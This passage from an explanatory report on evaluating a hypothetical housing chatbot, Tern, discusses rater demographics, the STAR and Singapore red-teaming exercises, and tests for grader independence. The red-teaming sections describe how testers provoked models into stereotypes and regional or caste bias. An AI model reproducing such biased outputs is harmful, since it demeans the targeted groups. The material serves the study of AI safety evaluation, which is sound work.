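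HUMAINE's results on safety were much weaker. On "trust, ethics and safety", 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, against 10% when participants chose an overall winner. Participants mostly asked for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and such conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something dangerous. Petrova and colleagues conclude that testing safety needs specially designed scenarios. A thousand representative tenants chatting freely with Tern could show which version they like, but probably not whether Tern would help a stalker find a former partner's address.

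Prolific has a commercial interest in the main finding. It offers customers more than 300 filters for choosing participants by background, experience and other traits, so it gains if developers believe that unbalanced samples mislead them. It has released the data, so others can check the finding. Even a balanced sample of its participants could include some who helped to train a model they are comparing, as could the voters in Scale's Showdown ranking.

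### How an average hides an objection

Suppose Tern tells tenants with mouldy walls to cook less curry. The developer shows the reply to 100 raters, 90 from the majority population and 10 of South Asian descent. Nine of the 90 object (10%), as do six of the 10 (60%), so 15% of all raters object. If the developer rewrites only replies that more than 20% of raters object to, it will leave this one unchanged.

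The average would also be 15% if both groups objected equally often, so it can't show a split. This problem can occur even when the panel is representative. If a tenth of Tern's users are of South Asian descent, a proportional sample gives them a tenth of the votes. Adjusting the results to census figures, as HUMAINE does, is the right way to estimate what the whole population prefers, but the majority can still outvote a small group.

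The developer can report the rate for each group, but ten people are too few to measure a group's rate well. Six objections out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 31% to 83%. With 100 raters of South Asian descent and 60 objections, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. The developer can recruit that many and still give them a weight of one tenth when it calculates the overall average. Large studies have the same problem. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reanalyses HUMAINE's votes on 15 models, had 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. Other things equal, the margin of error for the smallest group is about three times as wide as for the largest.

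How the developer should respond to the 60% depends on the raters' role. If it wants to know whether the reply insults people of South Asian descent, the raters of South Asian descent are the best witnesses, and the other 90 verdicts matter little. If the raters are deciding for the public how blunt Tern should be about cooking and damp, the majority may be entitled to prevail. But Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others, and a group that makes up a tenth of every panel may lose nearly every time.

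Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often such splits occur. They divided countries into four quadrants by whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values and towards survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that one quadrant would probably call unsafe and all the others safe. In one example, a commenter asked how many more decades the Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant objected, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items showed such a split. In the larger part of DICES, 130 of 990 conversations did. Only raters from one quadrant objected to 107 of these, and only raters from the other quadrant objected to the remaining 23.

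The 10% figure is rough because an item can count as split by chance, without any cultural difference. The test requires only three raters from a quadrant, and when two quadrants have three raters each, two objections in one and none in the other is enough for a split. If 30% of people in both quadrants objected to an item, it would still count as split about 17% of the time. Most of the datasets had far more raters per item, so chance can't explain all the splits. With a stricter threshold, the share of split items fell to about 3%.

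Asking a language model to stand in for the missing raters would be much cheaper. Saakyan and colleagues tried this with four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On the only dataset in their test that covered all four quadrants, the models did no better overall than a program that always answers "unsafe". These were small models, and today's strongest models might do better. Two fine-tuned models were more useful for finding items on which quadrants would disagree, so a developer with little money could use one to choose which replies to show a wider panel.

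### Red-teamers and raters from the group under attack

Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people from a targeted group are better at provoking and recognising abuse of that group. In the study, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed company model. Each red-teamer received randomly generated instructions with up to five elements, such as the safety rule to break, how hard to push and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group defined by race, gender or both. The random instructions spread the attacks over all the groups. Without them, testers tend to concentrate on whatever is familiar or easy.

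Two raters from the targeted group then judged on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained why. If their ratings were two or more points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just siding with one rater, and their explanations often showed that a term in the rule was unclear. For example, raters could disagree about whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes" it.

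As a control, the researchers deliberately gave some conversations to raters from outside the targeted group. Raters from inside the group found a broken rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30%, but its table gives 39%, and also 41% for each of the two rules separately. The 30% figure therefore looks like a mistake, and the real gap is probably around five points. The gap was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not statistically significant for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Most conversations had only one kind of rater, so differences between the conversations may account for part of the gap.

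A higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate, since there is no answer key for hate speech. The raters' explanations are better evidence that insiders noticed something outsiders missed. Insiders more often objected to indirect references to their group and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often thought a disclaimer made a reply safe, but they also objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A panel with both kinds of rater would catch more than a panel with only one.

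Matching attackers to the group they targeted made no clear difference to their success. About half of the attacks on a group came from its own members and the rest from a control group of outsiders. Members got the model to break the intended rule 26% of the time and outsiders 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. On this evidence, Tern's developer should spend its recruiting money on matched raters before matched attackers.

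The design also revealed a fault that separate tests for race and gender could have missed. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although it treated no single race or gender significantly worse. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversation topics with those from two earlier exercises, which had concentrated on crime, passwords and personal data. That comparison can't show that the earlier testers were worse at finding prejudice, because only STAR's testers had instructions to look for it.

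STAR's raters and attackers weren't independent of each other. Of the 313 participants, 225 were attackers and 286 were raters, so at least 198 did both. Nobody saw the same conversation twice, but people who had spent hours trying to break a rule may have formed a shared idea of what breaking it looks like.

### Singapore's challenge and other public exercises

STAR's participants all lived in the United States and worked in English. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a much more international exercise in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs public tests of AI. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in language, culture and society came from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people took part online. They looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and in their own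 languages, with instructions to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that the visiting experts flagged, and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged in the online round.

Before testing, the experts from each country chose the kinds of bias that worried them most. Indian participants put caste first, and five of the nine countries named prejudice between regions. Neither is a category in BBQ, a widely used test of bias that reflects American concerns, so a developer relying on BBQ would not have looked for them. In one accepted finding, a model was asked in Hindi where a neighbour who cooks smelly food must come from, and named the state of Uttar Pradesh. Questions that invited a flattering comparison, such as which province has the best-looking people, were especially good at exposing bias.

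The challenge had no control group, and two of its figures are easy to misread. In the experts' round, 69.4% of the accepted findings were in regional languages. This suggests that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but the report doesn't give the number of attempts in each language, and participants may have been more fluent in their own. Participants needed only one message for 86.1% of the findings, but the scoring rewarded this, with three points for a finding that took one message and one point for a finding that took three.

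IMDA acknowledges other weaknesses. The participants put different questions to different models, so the results can't rank the models. Some questions forced a choice between two groups, and a model that always picks the group named first would look prejudiced. Repeating the question with the groups in the opposite order would show whether this was the cause. Judging the replies was the hardest part of the project, and the share of flagged replies that annotators accepted varied widely between countries. In the experts' round, each country had one appointed annotator for its own language, so a national result could depend on one person's idea of harm. AI Singapore, Singapore's partner institute, also had a conflict of interest because it had built one of the four models. Code names hid the models' identities from the participants, which reduces this problem.

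Organisers have since tried other formats. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews Singapore's challenge alongside two American exercises from 2024, including a virtual event open to all US residents. An open invitation attracts people with time and an interest in AI, so the participants won't necessarily resemble the public. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a new round in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications. Local knowledge may still help people find a leak, but grading one should depend less on the rater's background, because others can check whether the application revealed the data.

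### The price of matching, and where it adds little

STAR took 3,236 hours of participants' time, or about 23 minutes per conversation, with half spent on attacks and half on judging them. At Prolific's recommended minimum of $12 an hour, wages would come to nearly $39,000, before recruitment, fees and the researchers' own work. That is very little for a developer the size of Google, but a noticeable expense for a housing office.

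Small demographic groups are hard to recruit from, even with money. STAR recruited fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than intended. Only 1.9% of its participants, about six people, described themselves as non-binary. If six people give all the verdicts on abuse of non-binary people, losing one of them could change the result.

Any of the six may also disagree with most of the group they belong to. If 60% of a group objects to a reply, a member chosen at random will have no objection 40% of the time, and most members of a random panel of three will have no objection 35% of the time. A developer who then reports that "the community" approved would be wrong about the community and unfair to the raters, who never claimed to speak for it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that data on cultural differences can encourage stereotypes about individuals, and that collecting more details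 about raters makes them easier to identify.

Matching by identity also sends the worst material to the people it is about. In STAR, members of a group read most of the abuse the model produced about that group, and some of them had to provoke it. The researchers let participants rest and opt out, and paid them by the hour so they had no reason to rush. These precautions help, but the same people still bear the burden. If the hypothesis about strained raters is right, long exposure could also shift their later judgements. Using outsiders for the attacks would spare the targeted group some of this exposure, and STAR's results suggest that little would be lost.

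A representative panel can also share the prejudice that an audit is meant to detect. If most of a city's residents hear a minority dialect as rude, an audit of the tenants' forum filter needs a panel in which people who know the dialect are heavily overrepresented.

Demographic matching adds little when the main difficulty is technical, such as calculating a tenant's notice period. Using experts instead of the public doesn't remove disagreement, though, and a developer that hires only one expert may never discover how much there is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored AI replies about mental health on a five-point scale. One expert's average was 4.19 and another's was 3.64. The more generous expert gave the higher score in 52% of comparisons and the lower in 15%, so they were applying different standards and not just making random errors.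 The stricter expert gave 92% of replies a 2 for keeping proper boundaries. A developer that hired only the generous expert would have reported that the model was noticeably safer.

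## How can one tell whether the graders were in fact independent?

A contract can keep Alder from grading Tern, but it can't show whether another vendor uses the same people, written rules or software as Alder. The housing office can look for these links directly or test the grades for signs of a shared source.

### Links that a contract doesn't show

The same people may work for both vendors. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), the English original of the feature about Katya, describes workers who sign up with Handshake, Micro1 or Alignerr while they wait for Mercor's next project. There seem to be no published figures on how many workers the large label vendors share. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which uses data from Scale AI, adjusts its headcount for people who work on several platforms but doesn't give the rate. In *Ghost Workers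 in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, 55% of 160 US data workers had at least one other job, which may not have been labelling.

The nearest figures on overlap between workforces come from research platforms. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) asked workers where they had taken part in earlier longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) named Prolific, another platform, 9% of the time, and workers on Toloka, a third, named Prolific 19% of the time and MTurk 17%. Each group's percentages add up to about 100%, so they seem to count studies rather than people. The share of people with an account on a second platform could be higher.

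Two vendors can also hire through the same subcontractor. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google, gets some of them from at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. In *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*, Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) describe a Bulgarian labelling company that passes work to charities and small businesses abroad. They also mapped 116 outsourcing companies that do data work, but left out those that rely on undisclosed partners. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, linked Amazon to 18 data firms, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. A developer with that many suppliers could easily miss a staffing agency that two of them share.

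Some links are hard to spot because one company uses several names. Surge AI's workers log in to a platform called Data Annotation Tech, and Scale's use Outlier or Remotasks. A buyer who searches raters' CVs only for "Surge" or "Scale" will miss these links.

Guidelines can pass from one vendor to another through the client. For Meta's image model SAM 3, researchers met the labelling vendor every week, answered its questions in a spreadsheet and kept adding difficult cases to the guidelines (*SAM 3*, 2025). This makes labels more consistent, but a developer who did the same with Alder and Birch would teach both the same rules. Guidelines can also leak. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes at least seven confidential Google instruction manuals that anyone with the link could open, though it doesn't show that a competitor copied them.

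Like Katya, workers often can't report a conflict because they don't know whose model they are grading. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* mentions gig workers in Africa who helped a US military unit without knowing it. This secrecy has one advantage for grading, since a rater can't favour a client whose name she doesn't know. An auditor with access to worker codes can check for conflicts without telling her whose model it is. The vendor could also ask her whether she has written or compared AI answers about housing in the past year. A yes wouldn't prove that she had worked on Tern, but the auditor could start with raters who said yes.

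### Raters who quietly use the same AI

Raters at unconnected firms can still produce related grades if they consult the same chatbot. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured chatbot use by matching workers' ChatGPT histories with their records on Prolific. The 408 workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT helped with only 1% of these, although 68% of the workers used it for at least one submission. Twenty-one workers made 64% of the assisted submissions, and the published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT for only about 5.5% of their submissions.

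The true rate of AI assistance may be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the study didn't cover. Assistance was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and expert grading is often both. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check because it covers only open-ended questions. Payment decisions didn't deter AI use either, since the worker was paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

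Suspected AI use varies widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey on drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people in each version. Judging by how people typed and pasted, they suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They couldn't confirm these suspicions, and they counted anyone with even one suspected answer. One Prolific group that was simply asked not to use AI had no suspected cases. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk lowered the quality of the data, and it wouldn't stop a rater from asking a chatbot which reply is better and then clicking on it.

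*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-generated ones. Fourteen of the 44 had seen very similar answers from different workers. Such similarity is the most worrying sign for independence, because several raters may be submitting one model's output.

How much this matters depends heavily on how often raters take their verdicts from a chatbot. If Alder's and Birch's raters each take a random 1% of their verdicts from the same chatbot, both verdicts on a reply will come from it about once in 10,000 replies. If they each take 80%, this will happen for 64% of replies.

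AI suggestions can also raise a model's score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers openly showed AI suggestions to some of 410 annotators, whose labels then moved towards the AI's. Models scored against these labels had F1 scores up to 0.56 higher in some categories, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when scored against labels from people working alone. A rater who secretly consulted the model that drafted Tern's training answers could inflate Tern's score in the same way.

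Vendors try to stop contributors from using AI. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public preference dataset, says its vendors, Scale AI and Translated, both took measures against AI use. Such measures don't always work. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. report that contributors to a Scale project for Google submitted gibberish and AI-written text in 2023 and 2024, and that some came back through a VPN after Scale removed them. Scale disputes the story and says it caught spam before delivery. Time pressure can also tempt competent people to use AI. One retail expert told Dzieza that she turned to Copilot and ChatGPT after her time limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half.

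### Crossed grading in practice

The published crossed experiments used language models in place of vendors, but Tern's developer could run a small version with Alder and Birch:

1. Both vendors label the same prompts, using their own people and guidelines.
2. The developer trains two copies of the same starting model with the same settings, one on Alder's labels (Tern-A) and one on Birch's (Tern-B).
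3. Both copies answer new questions that neither vendor wrote.
4. Raters from both vendors compare the same pairs of answers, in random order, without knowing which copy wrote which.

Suppose each vendor's raters make 1,600 comparisons, with these invented results:

| Raters | Prefer Tern-A | Prefer Tern-B |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's | 928 (58%) | 672 (42%) |
| Birch's | 784 (49%) | 816 (51%) |

Tern-A wins 58% of comparisons when Alder's raters judge and 49% when Birch's do. This nine-point difference suggests favouritism, as in the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude, but again doesn't show how much comes from each group of raters.

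A third panel can help show how much of the nine-point gap comes from each vendor's raters. If tenancy advisers who labelled for neither vendor prefer Tern-A 52% of the time, Alder's raters favour their own copy by six points and Birch's favour theirs by three. This estimate depends on the advisers' judgement, and their taste may be closer to one vendor's.

The difference might also be a coincidence of taste, unrelated to training. To check, the developer can train each copy a second time, since two training runs on the same labels can produce somewhat different models. It can also have both vendors compare two models trained on neither vendor's labels. If their preferences differ by nine points there too, the original result is much less convincing.

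If the difference is real, the developer can repeat the grading with new guidelines from an outside lawyer. If the difference shrank a lot, that would suggest the vendors' guidelines had caused most of it. If it stayed at nine points, the raters' habits or tools would be the more likely cause.

Two full-sized training runs would be expensive, so the developer might use a smaller model. Smaller models generally showed more favouritism in the experiments on preference leakage, so the result could overstate the effect on Tern.

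### How many judgements it takes

A small crossed test can easily miss a real preference. The number of independent judgements that each vendor's raters need to make is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two vendors' raters prefer Tern-A, and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. With z₁ = 1.96, the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. With z₂ = 0.84, it detects a true difference of size d 80% of the time (80% power).

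When both rates are near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, and a five-point difference requires:

n = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Detecting a ten-point difference requires about 390 judgements per vendor, and detecting a two-point difference requires about 9,800. Halving the difference quadruples the number of judgements needed, so a developer should decide in advance the smallest bias that would matter.

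These figures assume that the judgements are independent, but a rater who likes short answers will like them every time. If each rater makes m judgements, and two judgements by one rater have a correlation of ρ, the developer has to multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Assume that ρ is 0.05 and each rater makes 50 judgements. The multiplier is then 3.45, so detecting a five-point difference takes about 5,420 judgements from 108 raters at each vendor. If each rater makes only ten judgements, the multiplier falls to 1.45, and each vendor needs only about 2,280 judgements but 228 raters.

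Extra judgements from a small panel soon stop helping. With ρ at 0.05, even an unlimited number of judgements from 20 raters provides no more information than 400 independent ones. Detecting a five-point difference would take at least 79 raters per vendor, however many judgements each one made.

The same correction applies to the invented results above. If the 1,600 judgements were independent, the 95% interval around the nine-point difference would run from about 5.6 to 12.4 points. If 32 raters at each vendor made 50 judgements each, it would run from about 2.6 to 15.4. With the wider interval, the developer could still conclude that there was some favouritism, but couldn't tell whether it was trivial or serious.

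The budget should also allow for unusable work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable annotations from $40.98 to $93.33. At the higher price, 5,420 judgements from each vendor would cost about $10,000 in total, and comparing replies about tenancy law would probably cost more.

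### Tests on a finished model

The housing office can't train Tern twice, but it can have a second source re-grade a random sample of replies. The new raters shouldn't see the original grades or know which model wrote each reply. The sample should include replies from another model, preferably one that neither vendor helped to train, because Alder's raters may be lenient with everyone. Suppose the results are:

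| Model | Pass rate from Alder | Pass rate from Birch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Other model | 85% | 83% | 2 points |

Alder grades both models more generously, but the difference is eight points larger for Tern. With 400 replies from each model, the margin of error on those eight points is about seven, so the result is only suggestive. Re-grading can reveal favouritism or a difference in standards, but it can't show which vendor is right or find a mistake that both make.

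Experts can settle disagreements about accuracy. They should see the reply and both raters' reasons, but not which rater gave which reason. If Alder and Birch disagree on 60 of Tern's 400 replies and housing lawyers side with Birch on 45, Alder's raters probably have a problem with accuracy. If the disagreements are about tone, the lawyers would only add a third opinion.

Items with known answers can test for a particular suspected error. The housing office could insert 20 replies that state the repainting rule wrongly and see how many the raters pass. Someone other than Alder must write the answer key, or it may contain the same mistake. These items also catch raters who aren't paying attention, but they can't reveal an error that nobody thought to include.

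The same method can test for shared taste. The office could write two versions of each inserted reply with the same legal content, one ending with Tern's usual advice to see a solicitor, and show them to different raters. If Alder's raters pass the solicitor version more often and Birch's don't, Alder's raters are probably rewarding a habit that Tern learned from them.

To measure the raters' consistency, the office can mix some replies they have already rated back into their work two weeks later. Suppose they repeat their own verdict 80% of the time. If the inconsistency is random, two raters with identical standards would also agree only about 80% of the time. Agreement of 80% between Alder and Birch would therefore not be evidence that their standards differ, but agreement of 65% would be.

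Repeat ratings can't detect a stable bias, because a rater who believes the wrong repainting rule will apply it both times. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her ratings are consistent, but they may not measure what the developer intended. Asking her to explain a few verdicts would reveal more than having her rate the same items again.

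The most specific test checks whether grading errors occur where the training labels were wrong. It requires access to Alder's labels and lawyers to check them. Suppose the lawyers find that 40 of the 400 test questions concern rules that Alder's labels got wrong. They then mark Tern's replies themselves and count the raters' mistakes:

| Raters | Errors on the 40 questions | Errors on the other 360 |
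|---|---|---|
| Alder's | 24 (60%) | 18 (5%) |
| Birch's | 6 (15%) | 18 (5%) |

Birch's raters also make more mistakes on the 40 questions, so these are probably harder for everyone. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why Alder's raters make four times as many mistakes as Birch's on these questions and the same number elsewhere. The most likely explanation is a shared source, though the test can't show whether that source was the guidelines, the people or a chatbot. The test also works only on questions with right and wrong answers, so it can't detect shared taste.

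### When two vendors agree

Both vendors' raters may share a mistake, so Alder would not settle the question by pointing out that Birch gave Tern nearly the same score. If both groups believe that landlords may always charge for repainting, both will pass Tern's wrong answer. Crossed grading would miss the mistake too, because Tern-A and Tern-B would both have learned it and neither vendor would have a reason to prefer its own version.

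Very high agreement can be a sign that graders are not independent. If two vendors' raters are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 82%. If they agree on 98%, they either make far fewer mistakes or make the same ones.

Agreement also depends on how clear the questions are. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers disagreed more about ambiguous texts. Two verdicts on the same text were about 14 percentage points more likely to differ for the texts on which language models agreed least than for those on which they agreed most. A vendor could therefore improve its agreement figures by choosing clearer questions.

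The lawyers should therefore also mark some of the 340 replies on which Alder and Birch agreed. If they check 60 at random and find no mistakes, the housing office can be 95% confident that the two vendors are both wrong on no more than about 5% of the 340, or 17 replies.
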